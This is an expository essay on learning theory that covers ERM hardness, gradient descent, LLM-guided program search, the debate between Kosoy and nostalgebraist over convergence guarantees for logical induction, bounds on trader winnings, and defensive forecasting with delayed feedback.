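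Dropping the requirement that the output come from the original class can make a hard problem easy. Blum and Rivest consider a network whose output node computes the XOR of two hidden nodes. This network is also NP-complete to train if inputs can take three values. But a single node can fit any data that the network fits, if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. With 100 inputs, the node has about 5,000 weights, compared with about 200 for the network. The larger class has a much larger VC dimension, so although training takes less computation, the guarantee requires more examples.

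In 1989, Michael Kearns and Valiant proved that any polynomial-time algorithm that can learn small Boolean formulas, whatever form its output takes, could also break standard cryptography. A cipher that uses a secret 128-bit key to turn each input into a yes or no illustrates the idea. By the finite-class formula, about 1,900 examples are enough to determine the cipher's behaviour to within 5% error. But if the cipher is secure, no efficient algorithm can predict its next answer much better than by guessing. A modest neural network can compute the cipher, so no efficient training method can learn everything that networks of that size can represent.

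Kosoy's restriction to a "large natural class" is therefore unavoidable for neural networks too. The obstacle resembles the one that keeps polynomial-time markets from satisfying the logical induction criterion, except that it depends on cryptographic hardness, which is an unproven assumption, while the result about markets is a theorem.

### What researchers know about gradient descent

Gradient descent often solves the ERM problem outright. In a 2017 experiment, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on 50,000 small photographs with random labels. A standard network with about 1.6 million weights learned every label. When trained on the real labels, it again fitted all the examples, and it classified more than 85% of new photographs correctly.

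This doesn't contradict the hardness results. Blum and Rivest's examples are hard because the network has only two hidden nodes and must fit the data with no spare capacity. People usually train networks with far more weights than the data require, which makes fitting much easier.

The ability of networks to fit random labels does create a problem for the part of Kosoy's argument that relies on VC dimension. If a network can fit 50,000 random labels, its VC dimension is presumably at least about that large, and the VC bound for 50,000 examples is then vacuous because it allows an error of 100%. The VC dimension is still finite, so the theorem guarantees convergence with enough data, but the network already works with too little data for the guarantee to apply. ERM theory has finite-sample rates that logical induction lacks, but those rates don't explain the network's success in the case Kosoy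 chose.

Other bounds are tighter. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated error bounds of roughly 20% for networks that recognise handwritten digits, where the measured error was about 3%. Their calculation relied on the fact that small random changes to the trained weights increase the error only slightly. Such bounds show that a particular trained network generalises, but they don't explain why gradient descent found weights with that property.

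Mathematicians have proved some of what Kosoy hoped for. In 2018, Simon Du and colleagues showed that gradient descent brings the training error of a two-layer network to zero, under mild conditions on the data, if the hidden layer is wide enough. Their proof required a width that grows with the sixth power of the number of examples, or about 10^18 neurons for 1,000 examples, but later proofs require far fewer.

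But a proof that gradient descent reaches the best possible fit explains less than Kosoy's phrasing suggests. In Zhang's experiment, gradient descent also fit random labels perfectly, where there was nothing to learn. A large network can fit its training data perfectly in a huge number of ways, and the open question is why gradient descent tends to find ones that also work on new data.

Daniel Soudry and colleagues gave a partial answer for a single linear layer in 2018. They proved that if a straight boundary can separate the two kinds of examples, gradient descent on a standard loss converges to the boundary with the widest margin on either side. The distance between the learned boundary and this one shrinks only like 1/log t after t steps, so halving it can require squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Nobody trains long enough to get close to the limit,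 but the direction in which training moves is still informative.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that parts of a theory are emerging, in the form of a "mechanics" of the learning process. It also concedes that no unified framework yet explains why or how networks work, that most training methods were found by trial and error, and that theory has little influence on daily practice. Kosoy's 2017 remark that nobody knows why gradient descent works was an exaggeration even then, but it is still closer to the truth than the claim that we do know.

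The history doesn't help Kosoy's argument much either. Blum and Rivest wrote that back-propagation, the method of calculating gradients in a network with several layers, was one reason for the surge of interest in neural networks. People were already using it, although it ran slowly, and Blum and Rivest were trying to explain the slowness with their hardness proof. Researchers already had an efficient substitute for ERM and experiments in which it worked, so they didn't have to infer from the VC theorem that one was likely to exist. When Kosoy wrote, logical induction had no such algorithm or experiments.

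A better example for her side is the support vector machine, which Vapnik and his colleagues Bernhard Boser and Isabelle Guyon presented in 1992. Vapnik's theory suggested that a boundary with a wide margin can be learned from fewer examples than the number of inputs would imply. Finding the widest margin is an optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time, and for years the method was among the best available. The theory led to a practical algorithm because it identifies what to optimise with a limited amount of data, which a criterion that only concerns the long run does not.

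### Where gradient descent fails

Parity is the standard example of a simple rule that gradient descent struggles to learn. Someone secretly picks 10 positions in a 100-bit string and labels each string by whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to pick the positions, so by the finite-class formula about 700 examples would be enough for 5% error and 99% confidence.

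Gradient descent uses only averages over examples, and these contain almost no information about which bits matter until the network has nearly found the answer. On random inputs, any two different parities agree exactly half the time, so a network's current output can't correlate noticeably with more than a few of the possible parities. For a typical parity, the correlation is at most about one in four million.

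Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, turn this into a lower bound. If N is the number of possible parities and the algorithm rounds each example's gradient to b bits, a simple form of gradient descent needs on the order of √N / 2^b fresh examples to reduce the error to 25%. The bound grows quickly with problem size, but it is weak at this size. Here √N is about 4 million, so with 8-bit gradients the bound is about 16,000 examples, up to a constant factor, and with 32-bit gradients it falls below one.

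The difficulty is specific to the method. Each example is a linear equation in which only odd and even matter, and the unknowns specify which bits count. Elimination, as taught in school, solves 100 such equations in a fraction of a second. Exact ERM is therefore easy for parities, at least without noise, even though the method that works so well on photographs fails on them.

### Program search guided by a language model

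Singhal and colleagues also tested a different substitute for exhaustive ERM. They called it LLM-ERM in the October 2025 version of their paper and LLM-PV, for "propose and verify", in the 2026 version. They give a large language model labelled examples, and it proposes Python programs that might have produced the labels. They then run each program on further examples that the model hasn't seen and choose the one with the fewest errors.

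Each task came with 200 labelled examples, 100 for the model's prompt and 100 for choosing between proposals. The model could make up to five proposals and got no feedback on how they scored. Singhal and colleagues then measured accuracy on 10,000 new cases, half of them positive, so guessing scores about 50%. For comparison, they trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, by gradient descent. With 200 examples, the transformers stayed near chance on most tasks, so Singhal and colleagues also trained one with 75 million weights on 100,000 examples.

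The table gives the accuracy on three tasks with inputs of length 100. In the cellular automaton task, a simple local rule updates every bit, and the label is the parity of the result. The prime numbers task uses 100-digit numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the last digit alone never shows that a number is composite.

| Task | Transformer, 100,000 examples | GPT-5 proposals without tools, 200 examples | GPT-5 proposals with tools, 200 examples |
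| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity of 10 hidden bits | 50.7% | 50.4% | 100% |
| Cellular automaton parity | 50.4% | 50.2% | 100% |
| Prime numbers | about 60% | 52.9% | 100% |

The transformer fitted all 100,000 training examples in each case. Singhal and colleagues calculated that a program about as short as the correct one would be at least 98.5% accurate on any of the three tasks if it fitted the same data. A perfect fit is therefore strong evidence that a short program will be accurate on new inputs, but not that a large network will be. The transformer did learn the cellular automaton rule for inputs of length 20, with 99.9% accuracy, but the training data for that task covered up to a tenth of all possible inputs.

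With tools, GPT-5 found programs that scored 100% on ten of the thirteen tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on eight. Some programs found from 200 examples of length 10 were still perfect at length 100, whereas the trained networks fell to chance.

The column without tools shows why "up to five proposals" understates the computation the method uses. With tools, GPT-5 could write and run its own code before proposing anything, so it could test many more than five ideas on the first 100 examples. Singhal and colleagues attribute much of the gain to this search. The method still needs far less computation than enumeration, since there are about 10^210 strings of 100 characters.

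GPT-5 also had a large advantage in prior knowledge. Its solution for prime numbers was the Miller–Rabin test, a textbook algorithm, and most of the other targets are familiar exercises. When the label depended on whether the number plus 47 is prime, accuracy fell to 80.6%. On a task based on SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, it was 50.1%. The model could have written the correct program for that task, which takes only a few lines with Python's standard library, but nothing in the examples suggests it. On five ordinary data sets, including one for predicting income from census data, the method did about as well as conventional methods.

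The finite-class formula explains part of the success. At most five programs reach the final comparison, so the class has at most five members. If one of them makes no errors on the 100 held-out examples, its true error is at most about 6%, with 99% confidence. The bound holds however the model produced the program, so nobody needs to trust or understand the model.

The theory can't provide the probability that a good program is among the five. This depends on the chance p that a single proposal is good, which Singhal and colleagues treat as an unknown. By their theorem, five proposals give 99% confidence only if p is at least about 65%. If p were one in a million, the method would need millions of proposals. No theorem gives the size of p for a given task, and the only evidence comes from trying the method. The language model that makes p large was itself trained by gradient descent, so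 this practical version of ERM relies on gradient descent's success, which ERM theory doesn't explain.

A language model might also suggest promising traders for LIA's list. But LLM-PV works because it can check a proposed program in seconds against known answers, whereas testing a trader that bets on unproven sentences may require proofs that are never found.

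## The dispute over guarantees without rates

Nostalgebraist, who signed as Rob in the 2017 thread, had called the logical induction criterion "asymptotic" in the Tumblr essay. He admitted that the word was unclear and said he meant that the criterion separates traders that can win without limit from traders that can't, regardless of how quickly the market corrects the mistake a trader is profiting from. A market that corrects a mistake after three days and one that takes 10^100 days can both satisfy it.

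### Pointwise and uniform convergence

The missing rate matters more when we want many results at once. Suppose we care about a long list of mathematical patterns, and for each one some trader would get rich if the prices kept violating it. The criterion then guarantees that each pattern has a day after which the prices fit it to within a chosen margin. This is pointwise convergence, because the day can differ from pattern to pattern, whereas uniform convergence requires a single day that works for all of them.

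Suppose a market learns the kth pattern on day k². It eventually learns every pattern, but by day 10,000 it has learned only the first 100, and its prices may be wrong on all the others. The market learns any finite set of patterns by some day, but the criterion doesn't show whether that day has come. Nostalgebraist concluded that someone looking at the prices on a given day can't infer that any particular pattern holds yet.

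Kosoy replied that convergence "neither should nor can be uniform". She was right, as the sentences χₖ ("my price on day k is below 50 cents") show. Either χₖ or its negation is a theorem, but for large k both cost about 50 cents on day k. If a sequence has that theorem on day k and "0 = 0" on every other day, the price of each day's sentence therefore can't settle above 60 cents until after day k. Since k can be arbitrarily large, no logical inductor has a single waiting time that works for all such sequences.

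Ordinary learning has the same limitation. Kosoy's example was Bayesian inference with two hypotheses that make the same predictions until very late. If one source prints only zeros and another prints a million zeros followed by ones, nobody can tell them apart during the first million bits.

The commenter who used logical induction in research gave a similar argument about money. A uniform guarantee might require, for example, a day after which no trader can multiply its wealth by more than 1.01. But three consecutive digits of pi can be so far out that the market has no basis for pricing any of the 1,000 possible combinations above the others, so each is priced at about a tenth of a cent. A trader whose program happens to contain the right digits can buy the true sentence and multiply its money by 1,000. Programs can contain any fact, so there are traders like this for every later day too.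 The commenter therefore objected to treating every trader's profit as a mistake by the market, since its prices can't be expected to reflect everything that mathematicians will later prove.

The same commenter thought that the pointwise guarantee was stronger than it sounds, because one trader can enforce many patterns. Suppose a program writes down n theorems on day n. The conjunction of those theorems ("all of them are true") is also a theorem, so its price converges to $1. If one of the n theorems kept costing noticeably less than the conjunction, a trader could buy that theorem and sell the conjunction without risk. So from some day on, all n of the current day's theorems cost more than 99 cents. A single waiting time covers this growing collection, although it doesn't cover every such collection.

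Nostalgebraist found these points interesting but drew a different conclusion. Garrabrant and colleagues had themselves introduced the concepts of efficient traders and exploitation, so a critic may question the definitions as well as the theorems. He argued that the framework may be the wrong one if it makes the most obvious strengthening unattainable.

Nostalgebraist's complaint about the lack of uniform convergence goes too far, because Solomonoff induction doesn't converge uniformly either. Its total error has an explicit bound for each source, and the bound is higher for more complex sources. A logical inductor could have a similar bound without converging uniformly. The defensible part of the complaint is that the logical induction criterion gives no explicit bound, even one that varies from trader to trader.

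### Two ways to find a root

Nostalgebraist accepted that asymptotic results sometimes lead to practical algorithms, but he wanted to know what else has to be true for that to happen. He compared two ways of finding a root of a function, a point where its value is zero. Newton's method follows the function's slope from each guess to the next. The other method evaluates the function at every fraction, in some arbitrary order, and keeps the best one so far. It also converges, because there are fractions as close to the root as one likes.

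To find the square root of 2, the positive root of x² − 2, Newton's method repeatedly replaces a guess x with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.41667, then 1.414216. The fourth step gives 665,857/470,832, which is correct to 11 decimal places. A list of all the fractions between 1 and 2 in order of denominator reaches this fraction after about 67 billion entries, and no earlier entry is as close. If the list were in an arbitrary order, the fraction could appear arbitrarily late.

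Both methods converge, so a proof of convergence alone gives no reason to expect the speed of Newton's method. Another theorem, that each step roughly squares the error near a typical root, does explain that speed.

Kosoy saw two differences between enumerating fractions and logical induction. First, some method obviously converges to a root, but it is not obvious that any forecaster can withstand every trader on a list, so proving that one can is valuable even if the property is weak. Second, she found enumerating fractions contrived in a way that the betting construction is not, though she called this a subjective judgement.

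Her point about difficulty supports the claims that the standards are consistent and that a program can meet them, but not the claim about efficient analogues, since a theorem can be hard to prove and still give no information about speed. As for contrivance, LIA does contain an enumeration much like the one nostalgebraist described. MarketMaker goes through rational price lists one by one until it finds one close enough to a fixed point. But he was criticising a different enumeration, the list of traders, which the essay compared to a bot that produces every possible string of characters in arbitrary order.

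### Stopping the list of traders

To show how little that infinite list matters in practice, nostalgebraist imagined that LIA stops adding traders after number 3↑↑↑3. In Knuth's notation, this is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. Trader k starts on day k, so the shortened LIA gives exactly the same prices as the original through day 3↑↑↑3, and nobody would ever see a difference. But the proof that no efficient trader exploits LIA requires every efficient trader to be on the list, so it no longer applies, and neither do the theorems that rest on the criterion.

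The shortened LIA may therefore violate the criterion even though its prices are as good as LIA's for as long as anyone observes them. A logical inductor's prices can also be useless for that long. So we can't judge a market's quality within a human lifetime just from knowing whether it is a logical inductor.

Kosoy answered that no trader up to the cut-off can exploit the shortened LIA. Provability induction, for instance, needs one trader for each sequence of theorems and each margin. If the shortened list of traders includes the one for a given sequence and a margin of 1 cent, the prices for that sequence still end up within a cent of $1. Nostalgebraist countered that the paper's theorems describe infinitely many properties and a finite list preserves only finitely many, so "almost all" of them disappear. One would also have to work out which ones are left.

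This is a poor way to measure the harm. If the list is ordered by length, the first 3↑↑↑3 traders include every program that could fit into the observable universe, even with one bit stored on every atom, so the only properties lost are those whose traders nobody could ever write down. Kosoy was therefore right that stopping the list does no disproportionate harm. But in replying this way she also concedes nostalgebraist's main point, because the useful guarantees come from the traders near the front of the list and would hold without the rest.

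### Does the order of the hypotheses matter?

If LIA's results depend mostly on the traders near the front of its list, the order of the list matters. Nostalgebraist compared LIA unfavourably with structural risk minimisation, which penalises rules from classes with a higher VC dimension. He argued that a learner could take those classes in any order and still reach the best one in the long run, but that ordering them by VC dimension is crucial in practice because it puts a good class early enough to be found with limited data. LIA's theorems hold for an arbitrary list of traders, including one that starts with a trillion programs that do nothing.

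Kosoy denied that structural risk minimisation has a privileged order. Each class contains the one before, so the VC dimension can't fall from one class to the next, whichever classes one chooses. Someone with a countable list of rules can put them in any order and make the nth class out of the first n − 1. The order reflects what the user expects to be true. For example, people fit polynomials of low degree first because they expect real-world functions to be fairly smooth.

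Nostalgebraist pointed to Vapnik's 1998 textbook, which splits the error on new cases into the error on the examples and a term that depends on the VC dimension. Vapnik recommends the method when there are too few examples to ignore the second term. The formula for the error thus includes a preference for simplicity, which doesn't have to come from the user's expectations.

The weighted version for programs helps separate these claims. A program's error limit depends on the weight it had before anyone saw the data, and the proof works for any weights that add up to at most 1. A user could give a particular 1,000-bit program the weight 2^(−20), as if it were only 20 bits long, and with 1,500 examples its limit would fall from 47% to 1.2%. Similarly, a user could start with the class of all multiples of one complicated degree-50 polynomial. This class is very small, so its penalty is low, but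 it would almost never contain a good rule.

Kosoy was right that the mathematics doesn't determine which rules should come first, but it does limit how many can, as Nostalgebraist argued. Only about a million programs can have a weight of 2^(−20), and a class that can label points in many different ways gets a larger penalty. Nostalgebraist was also right about the practical difference, which is that structural risk minimisation quantifies the harm from a bad order and the logical induction criterion doesn't.

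Kosoy proposed ordering LIA's traders by description length, as in Solomonoff induction. She expected simple patterns to matter more than complicated ones (Occam's razor) and thought the essay's comparison with the string-writing bot overlooked this. When nostalgebraist wondered whether such an order would be computable, she explained that one can compute it by fixing a programming language, giving each trader's program a time limit, and weighting the program by 2^(−length). Nostalgebraist said he would be interested in results for an order like this. He suspected that those results, rather than the theorems for arbitrary lists, would determine whether methods like LIA work in practice.

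The initial weights can affect more than speed, because a market can correct bad weights only if the bets are eventually settled. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that chooses between 5 and 10 units of utility by consulting a logical inductor. The inductor resembles LIA, except that one trader starts with most of the wealth. That trader can bet that choosing 10 would turn out badly. The agent then chooses 5, so nobody observes the result of choosing 10, and the trader doesn't lose its money.

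### How much a trader can win

Kosoy thought it unfair to expect convergence rates from the first paper on a subject. She mentioned a 1962 paper by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which gives no rates and has been cited more than 500 times. They proved that two Bayesians who agree on which events have probability zero will, with probability 1, come to make nearly the same predictions. This "merging of opinions" is also a weak property, but Bayesian inference has stronger ones. Kosoy expected the betting construction to have stronger properties too, and later in the thread she gave an explicit bound.

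LIA has such a bound too, although Garrabrant and colleagues don't state it explicitly. The inequality in their proof implies that a copy with weight w can win at most 3/w dollars, because the other copies can lose at most $2 and MarketMaker lets the whole firm win at most $1. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b), so if the trader's possible losses stay below b dollars, it can win at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars from day k on. With a budget of $3, this limit is $48 for the first trader on the list and $24,576 for the tenth.

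If the list is ordered by program length, a trader with a 20-bit program is near position one million, and its limit is about 2^1,000,000 dollars. Kosoy's weights would replace 2^(−1,000,000) with 2^(−20), lowering the limit to 3 × 2^23, or about $25 million. These weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. TradingFirm would also have to admit more than one trader a day.

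In Kosoy's own framework, traders are called gamblers and the market is a forecaster. She lets the user choose a weight ξ(k) for each gambler and a weight ζ(c) for each budget c. If gambler k's possible losses stay below b, its possible winnings are at most

(average budget) / (ξ(k) × total weight of the budgets above b).

With LIA's weights, the average budget is $2 and the limit is 2 × 2^(k+b), so the first gambler can win at most $32, compared with $48 under LIA. The difference comes from the dollar that the firm can win against MarketMaker.

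A trader that reinvests its winnings can reach a limit of $25 million in far fewer bets than one that gains a dollar at a time, for which the limit is too high to be of interest. Suppose a trader starts with just under $3 and bets everything it has on each theorem in a sequence. It never loses, because theorems are always proved eventually. A share bought at 90 cents pays $1, so each bet at that price multiplies the trader's money by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. At 50 cents, each bet doubles it. The table shows how many such bets the trader can make before reaching the limit.

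| Trader, with losses below $3 | Most it can win | Bets at 90 cents | Bets at 50 cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First on LIA's list | $48 | 26 | 4 |
| Tenth on LIA's list | $24,576 | 85 | 13 |
| 20-bit program at position one million | about 2^1,000,000 dollars | about 6.6 million | about 1 million |
| 20-bit program, weighted by length | about $25 million | 151 | 23 |

The last row is close to what Solomonoff induction achieves. Solomonoff's mixture gives the next bit of a deterministic 20-bit source a probability of 50% or less at most 20 times, and LIA with Kosoy's weights can sell to the 20-bit trader at 50 cents at most 23 times. Both bounds grow with the length of the program, not with 2 raised to that length.

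This also bears on whether the choice of programming language would make much difference to a logical inductor weighted in this way, which Kosoy left open. Suppose that translating a trader into another language adds 200 bits. Its limit in dollars grows by a factor of 2^200, but at 50 cents this is only 200 more bets. Solomonoff's error limit would also grow by 200. Translation can also slow programs down, so the time limits would have to allow for that. None of this shows that the two markets would agree about sentences that nobody ever settles.

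The research commenter related LIA's bound to the "mistake bound" model in learning theory, which limits how many mistakes a learner can make but not when it makes them. Kosoy described her own bound in the same terms and said that it is "not really a bound on the time of convergence". She was right that the construction has stronger properties than the criterion. Nostalgebraist thanked her for pointing out the bound and said he would think about it.

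### Why the wait can still be long

A limit on the number of bets limits the waiting time only if the bets get settled quickly. Suppose the tenth trader on LIA's list bets on a sequence of theorems, one per day, and each proof arrives the next day. The trader can then buy again every day, so LIA can price that day's theorem at 90 cents or less on at most 85 days. (To satisfy the continuity requirement, the trader reduces its orders gradually at prices just above 90 cents.)

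Now suppose the proof of day n's theorem arrives on day 2n. The trader stakes everything on day 10 and gets its money back on day 20. It stakes everything again and waits until day 40, then until day 80, and so on. The number of bets is still at most 85, but the 85th would not settle until day 10 × 2^85, or about 4 × 10^26. Even if LIA finished a day's work every nanosecond, reaching that day would take about twelve billion years.

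During all that time, the limit on this trader's winnings allows LIA to charge 90 cents for theorems that should be near $1, and to set much worse prices on the days in between. From day 21 to day 39, for example, the trader has no money to spend, so its limit wouldn't stop LIA from pricing those 19 theorems at one cent each. Other traders could bet on them, but their money would be tied up in the same way. Spreading the stakes over many sentences doesn't help a trader if the price stays at 90 cents, because each dollar is still tied up until the day number has doubled.

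Larger errors disappear sooner. At a constant price of 50 cents, the trader can make only 13 bets, and the last is settled on day 81,920. If the delay before settlement is known, we can therefore calculate how long LIA can keep making an error of a given size. But no computable function bounds the delay for theorems in general, so the waiting times can be uncomputable even when there is an explicit bound on the trader's winnings.

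Kosoy and nostalgebraist cared about settings with different delays. She was mainly interested in forecasting, where the answer often arrives before the next question, and there the bound gives much of what he was asking for. He was criticising a paper about proofs, where the bound gives far less. He also insisted that his objection to the criterion applied to forecasting. It does, because the bound comes from LIA's construction and from Kosoy's, and the criterion itself contains no rate in either setting.

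### What the criterion is good for

Nostalgebraist thought that merging many traders into one might well lead to good practical algorithms, and that a faster version of LIA with a well-chosen order might perform well. But the theorem that no efficient trader exploits LIA wouldn't have made him more optimistic. If such an algorithm worked, he expected that the criterion would not fully explain why.

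The research commenter defended the theory but mostly agreed about practice. They regarded the traders as a class of models and saw no substantive connection to ensemble methods, which MIRI had presented as practical relatives of this kind of work. They doubted that a practical algorithm would resemble a logical inductor, partly because of the search for fixed points, which they thought nobody should put inside a loop without a good reason.

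Kosoy's best defence is that a weak result can be a necessary step. "Rome wasn't built in a day", she wrote. The bound on winnings supports her, because it follows from the same proof if one tracks the finite terms. The criterion alone does not imply such a bound, but someone looking for a way to satisfy it would find a construction that has one.

Nostalgebraist suggested that the criterion might at least serve as a sanity check, too weak to identify good algorithms but able to rule out some bad ones. He worried that it might rule out the wrong ones, because performing well in limited time might require exactly the failures it forbids. He raised this only as a possibility, but every market that runs in polynomial time does fail the criterion, so an algorithm fast enough to be useful would fail the sanity check however good its prices were. The explicit bound is easier to keep, because its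 proof covers one trader at a time and works as well for a list of a thousand traders as for an infinite one.

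## Forecasting by betting on one question at a time

LIA sets prices so that a weighted pool of gamblers can't get rich. Defensive forecasting applies this idea efficiently to a simpler task, in which a forecaster gives a probability for one yes-or-no question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, and learns the answer before the next question. According to *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Akimichi Takemura first proved a version of the method's basic result in 2004, twelve years before the paper on LIA. Kosoy has called defensive forecasting a historical precursor of logical induction.

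### The price at which the gambler stakes nothing

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe a game between a forecaster and a gambler. On each round, the gambler announces a continuous function S, where S(p) is the number of shares it will buy if the forecaster's probability is p. A negative number means a sale. The forecaster then announces p, and the outcome y turns out to be 1 for yes or 0 for no. The gambler's capital changes by

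S(p) × (y − p).

The forecaster follows a simple rule:

- If S is zero at some price, announce that price.
- If S is positive everywhere, announce 1.
- If S is negative everywhere, announce 0.

Because S is continuous, the rule covers every case. At a zero of S, the gambler doesn't bet. Otherwise it buys at $1 or sells at $0, and neither trade can make a profit. So its capital never grows, whatever the outcomes.

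This is LIA's MarketMaker step with a single sentence, and the price the rule chooses is always a fixed point of MarketMaker's map. Because there is only one price to set, the forecaster can find it by bisection. It evaluates S at the midpoint of the range from 0 to 1, keeps the upper half if S is positive there and the lower half otherwise, and repeats. Vovk and colleagues stopped after ten halvings. Twenty halvings leave a range less than a millionth wide. Trying prices one by one would take about a million steps to reach the same precision. No similarly fast method works for arbitrary orders on many sentences.

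The gambler can still gain a little from the small remaining error. Suppose it never orders more than 100 shares, and a one-cent change in price never changes its order by more than one share. After twenty halvings, it gains less than a hundredth of a cent per round, and each further halving cuts this limit in half.

An example by Philip Dawid shows that the method depends on the gamblers' bets varying continuously with the forecast. In his example, the outcome is yes whenever the forecast is below 50%, and no otherwise. LIA faces the same problem with the sentences "my price today is below 50 cents". A gambler that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50% would win at least 50 cents per share on every round. Against continuous gamblers, defensive forecasts converge to 50%, and Vovk and colleagues point out that an observer who can read the forecasts only to finite precision can't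 detect anything wrong with them. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) showed that a forecaster that may choose its forecast at random can also withstand discontinuous gamblers. Slightly smoothing the gamblers' orders turns the continuous method into this randomized one.

### A weighted pool of gamblers

A forecaster can withstand many gamblers by treating them as one. Gambler k starts with a capital of w_k dollars, and these amounts add up to $1. Each round then has four steps:

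1. Every gambler announces a continuous order that can't lose more than its current capital.
2. The forecaster adds up the orders.
3. Bisection finds a price at which the total order is zero, or returns 0 or 1 if there is none.
4. The outcome arrives, and the forecaster updates each gambler's capital.

The gamblers' total capital never exceeds $1 and none of them can go into debt, so gambler k, which starts with w_k dollars, can multiply its money by at most 1/w_k. If 1,000 gamblers start with equal shares of the $1, none of them ever has more than 1,000 times what it started with.

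The addition in step 2 corresponds to TradingFirm and the limit in step 1 to Budgeter. Budgeter's check is easy here because all earlier bets have paid out and only two worlds remain, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no. With 1,000 gamblers and 20 halvings, a forecast takes 20,000 evaluations of a gambler's order, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second if the gamblers use simple rules.

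How useful the pool's guarantee is depends on the gamblers in it. Vovk and colleagues start with a pool that tests only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. The pool's orders don't depend on the current price, so the forecaster always announces 0 or 1. The forecaster can keep the total of its forecasts within 1 of the total of the outcomes forever, even though the individual forecasts are useless.

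A better pool tests calibration, which means that yes should be the answer about 40% of the time when the forecast is about 40%, and similarly for every other probability. One gambler might buy shares only when the price is near 40%, with an order of ε times its capital. If it never multiplies its money by more than C, then after m forecasts near 40% the average outcome exceeds the average forecast by at most

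(ln C)/(εm) + ε.

If 50 such gamblers cover the range from 0 to 1, another 50 bet on no, and all have equal capital, then C is 100. With ε = 0.02 and 10,000 forecasts near 40%, the frequency of yes is within about 4.3 percentage points of the forecasts. Unlike the logical induction criterion, this guarantee has an explicit rate.

A forecaster can be calibrated and still ignore useful information. Someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day may be perfectly calibrated without ever checking for clouds. Vovk and colleagues therefore let the gamblers' orders depend on any data the forecaster has, so that a gambler can profit if the forecaster ignores the clouds.

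Vovk and colleagues also tested a simplified version on artificial data. When each gambler bets a very small share of its capital, the total order at price p is roughly the sum of the forecaster's past errors, with errors made at prices close to p counting most. The forecaster picks a price at which these errors balance. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which follows the frequency of ones so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began and rose again when the ones began, with a pause around 50%.

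### From gamblers to experts

The gamblers can also be forecasters themselves. Suppose gambler k has capital K and believes that the probability of yes is v. John Kelly showed in 1956 how much to bet for the fastest long-run growth, and at price p his rule gives an order of

K × (v − p) / (p(1 − p)).

(This is continuous except at prices of 0 and 1, which the forecaster can avoid if every v lies strictly between 0 and 1.) The orders add up to zero when p is the average of the gamblers' beliefs, weighted by their capital. Gambler k's capital K becomes K × v/p if the answer is yes and K × (1 − v)/(1 − p) if it is no. This is Bayes' rule with capital in place of probability.

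For example, if two gamblers have 50 cents each and assign probabilities of 70% and 40% to a yes, the price is 55%. If the answer is yes, they end up with about 64 and 36 cents. If they assign the same probabilities to the next question, its price is about 59%. LIA's TradingFirm, by contrast, keeps its weights fixed.

Defensive forecasting against Kelly gamblers therefore produces a Bayesian mixture, and the limit on the gamblers' winnings limits how far the mixture's total log loss can exceed that of the best gambler. With 1,000 gamblers who start with equal wealth, the excess is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however many rounds there are. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Solomonoff made the same argument for a mixture over all programs, but a list of 1,000 forecasters is short enough to run. *Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function*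 uses defensive forecasting to prove similar bounds for other loss functions.

The general form of this problem is called prediction with expert advice. On every round, each of N experts has a loss between 0 and 1. The forecaster gives each expert the weight e^(−ηL), where L is that expert's total loss so far and η is a small positive number. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The forecaster's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses, and its regret is its total loss minus the best expert's total loss.

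To bound the regret, we follow the sum of the weights before rescaling. This sum starts at N and can't fall below the best expert's weight. On each round, its logarithm falls by at least η times the forecaster's loss, minus η²/8. After T rounds,

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η makes the right-hand side √((T/2) ln N). With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 186, or less than 0.02 per round. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) uses a looser version with ηT in place of ηT/8, which gives about 526. The square root can't be avoided in general, and *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* (2019) cites a lower bound of order √(T ln N).

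These rates require a finite list of experts or a weighted one, in which case ln(1/w) replaces ln N for an expert with weight w. They also require each answer to arrive before the next forecast. The rates are relative to the experts' performance, so if all 1,000 experts are bad, the forecaster may be just as bad. When the experts are well chosen and the questions are answered promptly, we have efficient methods with guarantees like those Kosoy hoped for. But these methods are older than logical induction, so they aren't evidence that its theory helps people find practical algorithms. Logical induction must also handle late answers and many linked questions at once, both of which make the problem harder.

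### When answers come late

Suppose every answer arrives 99 rounds late. The forecaster can run 100 copies of the same method in rotation, so that each copy has its answer before its next turn. Each copy handles 100 of the 10,000 rounds and has a regret of at most about 18.6, so the limit on total regret rises from about 186 to about 1,860. The Bayesian mixture's limit rises from 6.9 to 691 nats.

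Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, extend this construction to varying delays by adding a new copy whenever all existing ones are waiting. If the regret without delay is at most f(n) after n rounds, a fixed delay of τ rounds raises the limit to

(τ + 1) × f(n/(τ + 1)).

No forecaster that eventually learns every expert's loss can improve on this in the worst case, because the outcomes might change only once every τ + 1 rounds, and all the forecasts for one outcome would then be due before the first answer arrives. Delay does much less harm if the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed source. It then adds only a term of the order of the number of outstanding answers, because old answers remain informative about new questions. Proofs don't arrive as draws from a fixed source, so a guarantee for mathematics can't rely on this case.

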